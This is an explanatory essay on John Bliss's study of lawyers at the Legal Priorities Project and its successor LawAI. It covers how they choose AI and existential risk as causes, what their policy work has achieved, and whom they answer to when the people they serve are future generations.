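# John Bliss's "Existential Advocacy": a study of lawyers working on AI safety and existential risk

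## What did John Bliss study, and how?

*Existential Advocacy* is a 2024 article by John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, about lawyers who work to prevent human extinction and other catastrophes from which humanity could never recover. These lawyers work mainly on behalf of people who do not exist yet, and who therefore cannot hire, instruct or complain about a lawyer as ordinary clients can. Many of these people will never exist if the work fails. Bliss wanted to know what it means to be a lawyer for them, and he presents the article as the first empirical study of the subject. He coined the term "existential advocates" for the lawyers and the non-lawyers who do legal and policy work beside them, though they do not generally use it themselves.

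Bliss has a law degree and a doctorate from Berkeley. His profile at the University of Denver Sturm College of Law describes earlier research on law students who lose their idealism, the early NAACP's campaign for fair housing, and the first generation of animal rights lawyers. He posted a draft of "Existential Advocacy" on SSRN, a repository for working papers, in 2022. The Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics published the final version in its winter 2024 issue (volume 37, page 39), with the added subtitle "Lawyering for AI Safety and the Future of Humanity". Bliss's 2026 curriculum vitae lists a book on the wider movement, *The Maybe?! Movement*, as due in 2027.

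Bliss did most of his observation inside one small non-profit, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), which has since become the Institute for Law & AI. According to its founding announcement, the idea for LPP came out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018. Students and a visiting professor there set it up in 2020. Bliss calls it the only legal organisation in the world focused on existential risk. About a dozen people, with legal training from several continents, attended its weekly staff meetings, nearly always by video. In its annual report for 2022, LPP reported a core team equivalent to 6.1 full-time staff and spending of about $1.1 million. LPP began as a research group, and during Bliss's months there it was assembling a litigation team made up of a human rights attorney from Costa Rica, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer.

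### The risk these lawyers work on

An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of a worthwhile future for humanity. Such a loss could come from a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, or from a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. A war that killed hundreds of millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify. Researchers call that a global catastrophe, which one common definition describes as an event that causes at least ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage.

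Bliss relies on *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, for estimates of existential risk. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 6. He assigned 1 in 10 to artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with ours, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics and another 1 in 30 to unforeseen human-made dangers. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. AI therefore makes up more than half of Ord's total.

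These numbers are one philosopher's guesses, made before ChatGPT existed. There is no record of past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. Ord conceded that the numbers were highly speculative, but he thought a rough number was better than a vague phrase like "low probability", which people tend to take as a reason to ignore the risk. In arriving at 1 in 6, he also assumed that humanity would start to take the dangers seriously in the coming decades and so halve them. Bliss cites other estimates that differ from Ord's. The philosopher William MacAskill put the risk at probably below 1 percent over the century, while participants at an Oxford conference, surveyed in 2008, gave an average of 19 percent by 2100 for extinction alone.

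That spread matters less to the lawyers than one might expect. None of those Bliss met claimed that the world was highly likely to end soon. Their argument depends only on the loss being enormous and its probability being too large to neglect, and 1 percent would be enough. People who reject the argument usually object to how it weighs a speculative harm against certain ones, and refining Ord's estimates would not settle that disagreement.

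The argument draws on effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good; Bliss treats the existential advocates as roughly a subset of it. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now, and its strong version holds that they matter most. Most of the people Bliss discussed it with had doubts about the strong version. People can worry about extinction without being longtermists, because it would kill everyone alive and many precautions against it would also help against smaller, more likely disasters. Longtermists also count the loss of all the people who would never get to live. Readers who think that never existing harms nobody will give that loss no weight, so for them the case depends on the harm to people alive at the time.

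### What scholars say about lawyers and social change

Bliss approaches this group as a scholar of social-change lawyering, which is legal work meant to advance a cause or movement as well as, or instead of, an individual client's interests. Much of the scholarship on such work is critical. Stuart Scheingold wrote of a "myth of rights", the belief that a right won in court will deliver what it promises, and Gerald Rosenberg called the hope of social change through the courts a "hollow hope". On this account, a judgment changes the law, but either little changes in practice or opponents mobilise and reverse the gains. Critics also fault the lawyers for putting litigation ahead of grassroots organising and legislation, a charge they have made even against the lawyers of the American civil rights movement.

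A second complaint is that lawyers tend to take over a movement's agenda and steer it toward what courts can grant. Derrick Bell argued in 1976 that lawyers fighting school segregation served both their clients and their own ideal of integration, and that the two sometimes conflicted.

In a January 2023 talk, which McGill EA x Law summarised with his approval, Bliss described the first problem as a chicken-and-egg one. Courts that move before the public does are accused of judicial activism, yet public opinion hardly shifts without a push from the law. The field's dominant answer is now "integrated advocacy", which combines litigation with legislation, public persuasion and organising. Its best-known example comes from the legal scholar Scott Cummings. Campaigners for same-sex marriage in the United States looked for a good test case, but they also ran local legislative campaigns, partly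 to win over "hearts and minds", and so built a visible demand for reform. As Bliss retells it, that demand may have helped judges take a step in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) that would once have seemed very bold, and helped the public accept the result.

Bliss is right to say only "may". The marriage equality campaign won, but a single success cannot show which parts of the campaign made it succeed. The example is also hard to apply to the lawyers Bliss studied. Same-sex couples could vote, march, talk to their neighbours and tell their lawyers when they disagreed, but future generations can do none of this. As one of his interviewees put it, they "don't get to chime in because: no time travel".

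So Bliss takes the two old complaints and turns them into the two questions of his article. One is efficacy: how can lawyers make a difference to a problem so large, uncertain and abstract? The other is accountability: whose interests and instructions must they answer to when the people most affected cannot speak? (His name for the advocates' own answer to the first is the "priorities methodology", a procedure of choosing the cause and then the strategy with the greatest expected effect.)

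### Three years of fieldwork

Bliss did most of his research by observing LPP for five months in 2021 and 2022, when he sat in on 59 virtual meetings. LPP let him into its weekly staff meetings, small-group meetings, research workshops and online discussions, and gave him internal documents. He also went to more than twenty conferences and workshops in the field, visited Oxford, London, Geneva, Washington and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and followed the movement's forums, podcasts and newsletters. He interviewed 53 people, who between them worked full-time for eighteen organisations. He began each interview by asking how the person had come to care about existential risk, then asked about the culture of the organisations they had known (how people there handled disagreement, emotion and group identity), and finished with legal strategy. He also asked the lawyers how their professional identity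 fitted with being an activist.

Bliss describes this work as a three-year study. In his 2022 draft of *Existential Advocacy*, he called it "year-long," and the summary of his January 2023 talk already mentions more than fifty interviews. So he did nearly all of the interviewing before the spring of 2023, when prominent AI researchers signed a public statement on extinction and governments began to respond. In the later period, he stayed in contact with the field and added many footnotes. The article is therefore mainly evidence of what these lawyers thought and did in 2021 and 2022.

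Bliss's main method was ethnography, which comes from anthropology. An ethnographer joins a community and keeps detailed notes on how its members behave and talk, and on what it is like to be among them. The ethnographer then tags passages that share a theme and builds a general account, which social scientists call "grounded theory", from the themes that recur. For example, Bliss noticed that people at LPP often asked for a round of counterarguments and were unusually kind to one another while giving them. He wrote "supportive dissent" in his field notes, and the phrase became the name of one of the four cultural norms he uses to organise his findings.

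A researcher testing a hypothesis commits to a prediction first and then collects data that could prove it wrong. To test whether LPP tolerated more dissent than other workplaces, Bliss would have had to decide in advance what counts as dissent, count it, and do the same at, say, a civil rights organisation of similar size. He did not do this and does not claim to have. His comparisons rely on published studies of other movements and on his own experience of academic life. Collecting data before making predictions was sensible because nobody had yet described the group, and an outsider in 2021 could hardly have known which predictions were worth making.

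The choice of interviewees is a more serious limitation. Bliss lists LPP's team, affiliates and summer fellows, along with legal and political advocates at other organisations working on existential risk, but not the legislators, officials and judges they hope to persuade. This may not matter much for accountability, where the question is how the advocates understand their own duties, but it matters a good deal for efficacy. The interviews record what the advocates believe will work, without confirmation from the people they are trying to influence.

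### The observer who joined

Bliss writes that he went from observer to active participant during the study. After the formal observation ended, he kept attending LPP's meetings and contributing to its strategy discussions. He generally agrees that existential risk matters and that this community is taking useful steps against it. He presented early findings to the LPP team several times and invited participants to comment on a draft. He also warns that joining a group can lead a researcher to portray it too kindly, and that his good relations with this one have probably influenced some of his interpretations.

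Bliss had closer ties to the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) than his article discloses, though this doesn't show that he distorted any findings. His curriculum vitae of November 2022 lists a senior research fellowship at LPP for 2022–23 and two joint projects with its director, Christoph Winter, and others. In its report for the same year, LPP described him as spending a one-year residency there and listed "Existential advocacy", a study of which LPP was the main subject, among its own academic papers. In the article's author note, Bliss thanks Winter and LPP for access, names a University of Denver professorship as his source of funding and reports ethics approval, but does not mention the fellowship. His 2026 curriculum vitae dates his affiliation with the Institute for Law & AI to 2021, the year the observation began, and the institute still lists him as a senior research affiliate.

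It would matter less if others could check the material, but they mostly cannot. Nearly all the quotations are anonymous, many of the documents are internal papers "on file with author", and Bliss says his analysis is informed by hundreds of hours of informal conversation that he neither quotes nor paraphrases. The law professor Steven Lubet has made a similar complaint about ethnography in general. In the *Ipse Dixit* episode *Steven Lubet on Ethnography and Evidence*, he questions the factual accuracy of some ethnographers' claims and compares their practices with the rules of evidence in litigation. By a trial lawyer's standard, much of *Existential Advocacy* would be one friendly witness's testimony about what unnamed people told him. The secrecy does have a reason, since a named critic of LPP in a field this small would have been criticising friends, employers or funders, and would probably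 have said less.

Bliss has three replies to such worries. The first is his disclosure, from which readers can tell in which direction to correct his account, though not by how much. Omitting the fellowship weakens it. The second is approval by the university's ethics board, which protects the people under study but has no bearing on whether he described them accurately. The third is that the community's strong commitment to inviting criticism somewhat reduces the pull toward a flattering portrait. This is close to circular, because the main evidence for that commitment is his own observation, whose reliability is in question.

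LPP's 2022 report gives some evidence of candour beyond Bliss's own notes. The report, written partly to attract donors, has a section on LPP's mistakes, including two short-lived hires and a months-long debate over strategy that left some staff unsure how their work fitted in. These mistakes concern how well LPP was carrying out its mission, though, and a group can be frank about that while seldom hearing from anyone who thinks the mission itself is mistaken. Bliss did hear long arguments at LPP over whether existential risk deserved priority at all, but the people arguing had already chosen to work on it.

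## How do these lawyers choose their causes and strategies?

The long arguments at LPP over whether existential risk deserved priority were part of the group's method. Most lawyers who want to change society start with a cause they care about and look for ways to help it. The existential advocates first try to work out which cause would let them do the most good, then ask what a lawyer could do about it. Bliss calls this the priorities methodology. It comes from effective altruism, whose followers have mostly used it to decide where to give money.

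### Choosing a cause

The advocates start from "cause neutrality", a willingness in principle to work on any problem. They then ask what they are trying to achieve morally. They often spoke of maximising well-being, as utilitarians do, but most had doubts about utilitarianism, and some called themselves "2/3 utilitarian". They agreed more firmly that distance should not reduce a person's moral claims. Effective altruists applied that idea to people in poor countries, then to animals, and more recently to people not yet born. Anyone who includes people not yet born will find it hard to rank many problems above human extinction, so they have made much of the choice before they compare causes.

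The advocates compare causes on three criteria. Importance is how many people a problem affects, and how badly. Neglect is how little attention the problem already gets, which matters because the tenth person to work on something usually adds more than the ten-thousandth. Tractability is whether further work would reduce the problem without doing comparable harm elsewhere. A cause has to do reasonably well on all three, because there is no point in working on even an enormous danger if nobody can do anything about it.

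Scholars who study other social-change lawyers find that they take up causes because of identity, values or ideology, or because money and openings exist. Often a community already has a grievance, and the lawyer turns it into a legal claim. According to Bliss, the legal ethics scholar Deborah Rhode found in *Public Interest Law* (2008) that only 14 percent of public interest law organisations used "extensive" formal processes to make decisions. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), the project's founder said that legal scholars should rank possible research questions, ideally using first principles and evidence.

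Rhode's figure shows how unusual LPP was, but not that organisations with formal processes choose better causes. Many successful civil rights campaigns began without such a process. A tenants' lawyer whose clients keep telling her that the heating is off can probably set her priorities without a three-day retreat. LPP had no such clients, so it needed a formal process more.

### From pandemics to AI

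LPP used this procedure to choose its own causes. Early in Bliss's study, it was concentrating on engineered pandemics. A pandemic could kill vast numbers of people (importance), governments were doing little about the risk (neglect), and LPP saw evidence that lawsuits could help with problems such as unsafe laboratory practices (tractability). The team also rated AI as highly important and neglected, but thought it less tractable. LPP moved towards AI after legal and political openings appeared. Staff discussed such changes at length, sometimes at what LPP called "theory of change retreats".

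This account is a little too simple, because the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) had already listed AI as one of its four current focus areas in its 2021 research agenda, along with synthetic biology, institutional design and research on research itself. LPP had therefore taken AI seriously from early on, and mainly changed its view of how much lawyers could do.

In its report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project gave its reasons for shifting further toward AI. Its staff now expected transformative AI much sooner, which they admitted they had not foreseen two and a half years earlier. ChatGPT and its successors had made policymakers and legal academics more willing to take AI seriously. Researchers were starting to agree on useful measures, such as safety evaluations and controls on the computing power used to train AI. The project also expected diminishing returns from its research on general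 legal protection for future generations. And audiences had grown wary of longtermism after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had pledged much of his fortune to reducing existential risk.

Most of this follows the method, which recommends changing priorities when the facts change. But public attention to AI makes the problem more tractable, which raises its priority, and less neglected, which lowers it. LPP argued that good legal advice had become more valuable because officials newly aware of AI's power might act without understanding how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the aims we intend, and might entrench bad rules. That is plausible, but the three criteria include no rule for weighing neglect against tractability, and someone who already wanted to work on AI could have used them to justify the move whether or not the public was paying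 attention.

One participant told Bliss that anyone who proved AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated". LPP's change of direction is weak evidence for that, because it took little courage to move towards the danger that Ord and most of the field already ranked highest.

### Working backwards from the goal

Once the advocates have a cause, they choose a strategy by working backward from the outcome they want. They write down that outcome, ask what would have to happen just before it, and repeat the question until they reach something a person could do this month. Philanthropists call the resulting diagram a theory of change.

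The goal at the top of LPP's diagram was a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded". LPP's staff conceded that this was far too vague to guide decisions, but they wanted to link every lower step to it. On one branch, the goal was for policymakers to know and value research on existential risk. To achieve this, LPP would need to get to know policymakers and encourage its own affiliates to take policy jobs. It would first need good relations with the organisations already doing policy outreach.

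Each link in the chain is an assumption. Policymakers may value a piece of research and still do nothing about it, or do something unhelpful. Drawing the links at least lets colleagues see and debate the assumptions. If a goal near the top changes, everything below it is open to revision.

LPP also planned to test some of the links. It proposed a "Most Important Case Hypothesis", which says that most of a law's net effect on society may depend on how well it handles a few extremely important situations. If so, researchers could study how a law would change the odds of one particular disaster instead of adding up all its effects. LPP wanted forecasters to estimate those changes, though it warned that the approach might fail. It planned a separate experiment in which real judges would decide the same cases about catastrophic risk under different laws, to find out which laws worked best and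 how readily judges would overrule a government.

### What would have happened anyway?

The advocates try to estimate counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. Even a strategy that leads to the right goal can be a waste of time if somebody else would have done the work. In an internal report on litigation, LPP told staff to consider the chance that a legislature or government would take up an issue anyway.

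Bliss watched staff at the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) debate at length whether to send formal comments on the proposed UN Declaration on Future Generations, even though the declaration closely matched LPP's mission. They asked whether their comments would make any difference and what else they could do with the time. Bliss does not report what they decided, but LPP later listed the declaration among the policy efforts for which it had done research.

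As an invented example, suppose LPP can spend 400 hours on one of two clauses in an AI bill. A clause protecting whistleblowers has a 50 percent chance of becoming law without LPP's help and a 52 percent chance with it. A clause requiring safety audits has a 10 percent chance without LPP's help and a 16 percent chance with it. If the clauses would do equal good, LPP should work on audits, because its help would raise the chance of passage by six percentage points instead of two. LPP should choose the whistleblower clause if that clause would do more than three times as much good as the audit clause.

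Nobody can measure whether the true ratio is two or four. The 52 percent can't be checked either, because the bill goes through Congress only once and nobody can see what would have happened without LPP's involvement. The calculation is still useful for finding out where colleagues disagree. Two people who both favour the audit clause may discover that one supports it because it would do a lot of good and the other only because it could pass. But people can mistake a guess for a finding when it is written as a percentage.

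LPP could not tell from the eventual result whether it had chosen the right clause, either. If it worked on the whistleblower clause, the clause would pass about half the time, but only one in 26 of those victories would be due to LPP's work. If it worked on the audit clause, it would usually lose, even in the version of the example where audits are the better choice. An organisation judged by its victories, whether by itself or by its donors, would drift towards working on laws that were going to pass anyway.

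### Courts, legislatures and international declarations

Until shortly before Bliss's study, effective altruists tended to assume, as one participant put it, that "litigation is useless, law is useless", and they advised law students to take well-paid jobs and give the money away. The advocates Bliss met had come to see more value in legal work, but they treated lawsuits as one tool among several, in line with the integrated advocacy that scholars now recommend.

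The tools vary widely in scope. A narrow lawsuit might force one laboratory to follow existing safety rules. A broader campaign might seek legal rights for future generations, criminal penalties for creating an existential threat, or changes to how several agencies regulate a technology. The tools also include international declarations and other "soft law", which no court can enforce.

The advocates compare strategies by separating direct effects from indirect ones. A direct effect occurs when, for example, a court orders a laboratory to stop a dangerous experiment and the laboratory stops. Indirect effects come through other people's reactions. A failed lawsuit may still show the public that a dangerous practice is legal, attract donors and recruits, or help the movement define the problem in its own terms. Soft law works almost entirely through indirect effects. One participant hoped it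 would "inform the common language that people use" about the future. Another was less hopeful and pointed out that governments had ignored the international health regulations during Covid. Those regulations are in fact legally binding, which makes the example even more discouraging.

Lawsuits can have real indirect effects, but these make it easy to excuse a bad strategy. If even a loss counts as useful because it educates people, no result can show that suing was a mistake. A lost case can also set a hostile precedent or convince people that the whole worry is science fiction. Lawyers who count the publicity from a loss as a benefit need to count these harms too.

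The advocates had doubts about every audience they might try to persuade, including legislators. They said legislators have no time because constituents constantly press them about immediate problems, and one participant said that in politics "long-term" means a year from now. Another guessed that 99.5 percent of policymakers do not realistically believe that humans could go extinct within a century. Some advocates ran workshops to explain improbable but enormous risks to policymakers. That guess may have made legislators sound harder to persuade than they were, since they can evidently vote for a precaution without worrying much about the danger. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which, as Bliss notes, requires federal agencies to assess existential risk.

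Participants worried that judges would be hard to persuade because they look to precedent, and there is no precedent for human extinction. Few judges have training in quantitative subjects, which makes it harder to convince them that a small probability of an immense loss deserves action now. But courts are used to protecting minorities who are outvoted, and judges routinely reason from abstract values, so several participants hoped they would extend human rights to people not yet born.

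### From LPP to LawAI

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) first pursued litigation, or at least prepared to, but by the time Bliss published, its litigation team had turned more towards legal advice on proposed laws and regulations. LPP was cautious even about this work because it had limited direct experience of policy and feared that a clumsy intervention could make an issue partisan or lock in a poor rule. It therefore planned to assist existing efforts rather than start its own. It also decided to concentrate more on American law, because an American company seemed more likely to build transformative AI if the technology came soon, and to write more short reports that officials could use quickly.

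LPP then became the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, and dropped its other causes. In *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, an undated account of its work and origins, LawAI explains that its leaders explored problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design and became convinced that AI was the "highest-priority legal challenge of our time". They also saw a shortage of rigorous legal research on it. These reasons reflect the criteria of importance and neglect. LawAI still has to choose among projects, but it is no longer neutral among causes, since an institute with AI in its name and a staff of AI lawyers could not easily go back to pandemics if the evidence changed.

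LawAI has grown quickly. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, staff numbers rose from 20 to 28 during the year, and spending reached $5.1 million, more than four times what LPP spent in 2022. LawAI received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships, up from 638 in 2024. The summer programme drew 4,971 of the 2025 applications, nearly eight times as many as the previous summer, and the rest presumably came from LawAI's first winter round.

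Some of its work has been close to lawmaking. Winter advised the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, on the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

In Washington, LawAI analysed a proposal in a large budget bill to stop American states from regulating AI. It briefed congressional staff and argued that the proposal raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which lets senators object to provisions in such bills that have little to do with the budget. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Within months President Trump was pursuing a similar aim by executive order, and LawAI was questioning the legal basis of that too.

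LawAI's more speculative work includes "law-following AI", the proposal that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions. Winter recommended it to a European Parliament committee in July 2025. He argued that laws come from democratic deliberation and voters can change them, whereas a company chooses its AI's values by itself. The idea is attractive partly because it does not require agreement on a complete theory of human values. But someone would still have to decide which country's laws an agent should obey, and what it should do when a law is ambiguous or unjust.

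None of these projects is a lawsuit. LawAI's three research teams cover American law, EU law and new legal ideas, and none is a litigation team.

The group's language has changed as much as its work. In 2020 the Legal Priorities Project said it would tackle "the world's most pressing problems", which for the time being meant protecting future generations. Two years later it described its purpose as research that "mitigates existential risk and promotes the flourishing of future generations". The group, now called LawAI, describes its aims as "security, welfare, and the rule of law". In its 2025 report, the phrase "existential risk" appears only in a former fellow's biography, and Winter writes about humanity's trajectory "for decades to come", whereas the group used to discuss millennia.

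The founders may have changed their minds about what matters most, or they may have kept the same aim and reworded it so that officials of any party could accept it. The second explanation would fit LPP's remark about the mood after FTX, but the published documents are consistent with both. The new mission is also broader, since someone who doesn't care about the far future could support all three of its aims.

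It is much harder to say how much safer this work has made anyone. Staff numbers, applications and LawAI's more than thirty publications in 2025 measure activity. The score of 9.6 that its EU summer fellows gave when asked whether they would recommend the programme measures how much they liked it. LPP's internal report had called for "specific measures of performance" that would show where theory and practice differ. Such measures are hard to find for existential risk, because success means a catastrophe does not happen, and in most years it would not have happened anyway.

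There is some evidence of intermediate effects. In April 2025 LawAI sent a California working group comments on a draft report about advanced AI and recommended substantive changes. LawAI was satisfied with the final version in June, and comparing the texts shows what changed, though not why. Two of LawAI's former research scholars started work at the European AI Office in 2025, a result LPP had planned for when it included policy careers for affiliates in its old diagram. The next link in the diagram is uncertain, because whether those appointments reduced any risk depends on who would otherwise have got the jobs and what they would have done differently. Winter's effect on the European code is uncertain too. The AI Office would have published a safety chapter without him, and LawAI's report does not estimate how much worse it would have been.

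## Whom do lawyers for future generations answer to?

Future people cannot ask LawAI to work for them or tell it to stop, even if LawAI could prove that its work made them safer. Bliss distinguishes the duty that a lawyer in this position might owe to a client, meaning a person or organisation she represents, from the duty she might owe to a constituency, such as a movement, the public or future generations. The advocates he met worried more about their duty to a constituency, which is harder to work out. But the duty to a client also matters, because a lawyer who breaks it can lose her licence, and LPP was preparing to litigate when Bliss observed it.

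### A client who wants to settle

Bliss finds almost nothing about constituencies in the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, the template for American states' rules for lawyers. He cites only the preamble, which calls lawyers public citizens with a special responsibility for the quality of justice. The numbered rules are mostly about clients. Rule 1.2 (in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021) requires a lawyer to follow the client's decisions about the objectives of a case and whether to settle it.

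Suppose a leak at a virus laboratory leaves a cleaner with permanent lung damage. A lawyer who works on catastrophic risk takes her case for free, hoping for a public judgment that will make other laboratories more careful. Before the trial, the laboratory offers the cleaner $900,000 if she keeps the terms and the details of the accident secret. She has debts and two children, and she wants the money.

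The lawyer must let his client accept the settlement offer. He can explain that she might win more at trial or get nothing, and that a public ruling could protect other people. If she agrees, he can ask the laboratory to pay the same sum and also publish an account of what went wrong. He can't hide the offer from her or misrepresent her chances to keep the case going.

Under Rule 1.2, the client decides whether to settle, however many lives the lawyer thinks a judgment would save. By the advocates' own arithmetic, settling can look like a terrible mistake. If a judgment would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an average of 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people now alive, before counting anyone unborn. Hardly any client's interests could outweigh that, so a lawyer who decided on this basis would override nearly every client who wanted to settle.

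The conflict exists before any settlement offer arrives. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest Current Clients* (2023), a lawyer has a conflict if there is a significant risk that his duties to a third person, or his own interests, will materially limit his work for a client. A strong wish for a precedent could easily do that. He may still represent the cleaner if he reasonably believes he can do so competently and diligently, the law does not prohibit it, he does not also represent the other side in the same lawsuit, and she gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. Even if she consents, the decision to settle remains hers.

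A lawyer or client may end the relationship if they disagree about something fundamental and can't resolve it, according to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.2 Scope of Representation*. But quitting over a good offer would hurt the cleaner and would not produce a precedent. The lawyer would have done better to look for a plaintiff who wanted a public ruling from the start, though even that plaintiff could change her mind.

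LPP's staff expected this problem and told Bliss that lawsuits aimed at remote effects might do nothing for the client, or might work against her. In an internal report, LPP said it wanted to "avoid the type of victimization" that some civil rights plaintiffs had suffered.

### What happened to the civil rights lawyers

Derrick Bell worked on school desegregation cases from 1960 to 1966 for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), which brought many of the lawsuits against segregated schools. In *Serving Two Masters*, Bell (1976) recalls some black parents from Leake County, Mississippi, who came to him in 1961 because they wanted to reopen an elementary school that the school board had closed. Bell told them that LDF no longer tried to make separate schools equal, but could probably help if they wanted to desegregate the whole system. The parents knew that only a few lawyers in the state would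 represent them, and only with a civil rights organisation's money. They later agreed, and the suit began in 1963.

Bell had given them what he thought was the best legal advice, and he believed the law entitled them to far more than a reopened school. But he later acknowledged they had never heard anyone argue the other side. The cleaner's lawyer could sincerely make the same mistake, by explaining the value of a precedent so well that the cleaner never seriously considers the money.

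By the 1970s the disagreement was public. Atlanta's school district had gone from 32 percent black in 1952 to 82 percent black in 1974, which left few white pupils to integrate with. Lawyers for the local NAACP branch negotiated a compromise under which the board would fully desegregate the staff and hire a black superintendent, but do much less to desegregate the pupils. Several thousand of the people the lawyers represented signed petitions supporting it. The national NAACP removed the branch president, who had supported the compromise, and LDF appealed on behalf of local black residents who opposed it. The appeals court eventually found that the district had done enough.

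*Race as identity caricature* (Brown-Nagin, 2003) summarises Bell's diagnosis of this conflict and similar ones in Boston and Detroit: LDF had failed to reconsider its policy of seeking racial balance as the only remedy. NAACP leaders had a serious argument for the policy, which was that any compromise with segregation would strengthen the whole system. Some black families in Atlanta agreed with them, and a lawyer can't simply follow the wishes of a divided constituency.

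LPP reconsidered its policies constantly, so it was less likely to fail in the way Bell described. But the clients Bell described had a safeguard that future generations lack, because they could write to the judge themselves. In Boston, the judge asked community groups to comment on the school board's desegregation plan. Black community leaders, who cared more than the lawyers did about the quality of teaching, wrote to him, and he later adopted several measures to improve the schools.

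### Working without a client

Lawyers can avoid most conflicts with clients by doing work that involves no clients. Model Rule 6.4 permits a lawyer to serve as a director, officer or member of a law-reform organisation even if its reforms may affect the lawyer's clients. According to a comment in North Dakota Courts' version, *Rule 6.4 Law Reform Activities Affecting Client Interests* (2006), lawyers in such an organisation generally do not have a client-lawyer relationship with it.

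Suppose the cleaner's lawyer also sits on a committee that is drafting a law on laboratory accidents. If he knows the draft could materially benefit her, he must tell the committee that a client may benefit, though he need not name her. The model rule does not require him to disclose that a client might lose. New Hampshire Courts' *Rule 6.4. Law Reform Activities Affecting Client Interests* covers both cases by replacing "benefitted" with "affected". New York's version, which the New York County Lawyers' Association discusses in *Formal Opinion No. 744*, tells lawyers to keep their duties to clients in mind when deciding how far to take part.

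These provisions protect clients and reform organisations, but they give the public and future generations no say in which reforms an organisation pursues. When LPP turned from litigation to policy advice, it avoided most of the conflicts in the cleaner's case, but it no longer had a client, the one person with the authority to overrule a lawyer.

### Can anyone represent people who do not exist?

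LPP's members regularly debated whom they answered to. In one meeting, Bliss offered them several names for their theory of accountability, and they objected to each. "First-principle accountability" captured their moral commitment but left out their methods for having the most impact. "Astronomical value accountability" referred to the number of people who might one day live, perhaps 10^16. They disliked it partly because it implied strong longtermism, which most of them doubted. "Future generation accountability" came closer, but it left out people alive now, whom they also wanted to protect.

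One participant suggested "internal accountability", as opposed to external accountability, where "you have direct feedback from living constituencies". On this view, lawyers who cannot hear from the people they serve must rely on the integrity of their own moral reasoning. That describes their position honestly, but it is a strange use of "accountability", which normally means that somebody else can demand an explanation and act if it is a bad one.

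Some participants doubted that they could "represent" future generations. Representation implies a fiduciary relationship, in which one person has a legal duty to act for another's benefit, and they thought this impossible without any communication from the people represented. But courts appoint guardians for babies, and sometimes for unborn beneficiaries of a trust, who can't give instructions either. A bigger obstacle is that nobody supervises LPP in this role. A court can demand reports from a guardian and replace one who does badly, but nobody appointed LPP to speak for future generations, and nobody can replace it.

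Bliss cites a proposal by the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill for citizens' panels with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. The panels would give lawyers something like a supervisor. The panellists would know no more than LPP about what people in 2150 will want, but they would have public authority to speak for them.

The advocates also addressed the problem of not knowing what future people want. They argued that future people, whatever else they value, will want their basic needs met, such as safety and the means of survival. Future people will also want to choose for themselves, the advocates reasoned, so we should avoid irreversible decisions. They called this second idea optionality. It appealed to them partly because values have changed so much over the centuries that ours may look wrong to our descendants.

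Both ideas are plausible guesses about what people will want, and both are reasons to prevent extinction and permanent tyranny. They are much less useful for deciding what people today should give up. Suppose a five-year pause in AI development would somewhat reduce the risk of extinction but also delay a cancer drug. Patients who die waiting for the drug have basic needs too, and they lose all their options. Deciding on the pause requires estimating how much it would help and then weighing future lives against present ones, and neither idea includes a rule for that weighing.

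Another difficulty with optionality is that some precautions are hard to reverse. A worldwide surveillance system might stop terrorists from building a deadly virus, but it might also let a government make itself permanent. An advocate who wants to keep options open must decide which loss of options would be worse, and people who agree on the principle will disagree about that.

To hold themselves accountable, LPP's members sometimes reminded one another that $5,000 spent on an event about future generations could instead save a child from a preventable death. This is a good habit and probably discourages waste. But the child has no way to object to the event, so the lawyers still judge whether it was worth the money.

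### What courts have accepted

Researchers in the field have counted references to future generations in 81 national constitutions. In Bliss's most striking example of a court enforcing such a provision, the German Constitutional Court found in 2021 that Germany's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it put off too many emissions cuts until after 2030. The court reasoned that the later cuts would have to be so drastic that they would restrict people's freedom, and it referred to "intertemporal guarantees of freedom".

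Living people, many of them young, brought that case and relied on their own rights. The court recognised that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but did not accept that people not yet born have individual rights that others could assert for them.

American federal courts have been less receptive, even to plaintiffs who are already alive. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government over its support for fossil fuels. A plaintiff in federal court needs "standing", which means showing an injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. In 2020 an appeals court dismissed the case on the last requirement, because it thought judges had no power to order and supervise a national plan for cutting emissions. The plaintiffs kept trying until March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That October a federal judge in Montana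 relied on *Juliana* to dismiss *Lighthiser v. Trump*, a challenge by young people to executive orders promoting fossil fuels.

International law has moved a little closer to the German position. In a non-binding advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice found that states have binding duties to protect the climate. The court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting those duties. This is useful to lawyers, but it does not give the unborn a claim of their own.

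A lawsuit to stop a dangerous AI system or experiment would avoid one of the problems in *Juliana*, because it is much easier for a judge to order one laboratory to stop than to redesign a national energy policy. But the plaintiff would need to show a sufficiently concrete and imminent injury, and a small chance that everyone will die is hard to present as one person's injury. A lawyer might therefore prefer a plaintiff who has already been hurt in a smaller accident, but that plaintiff, like the cleaner, would have the right to settle.

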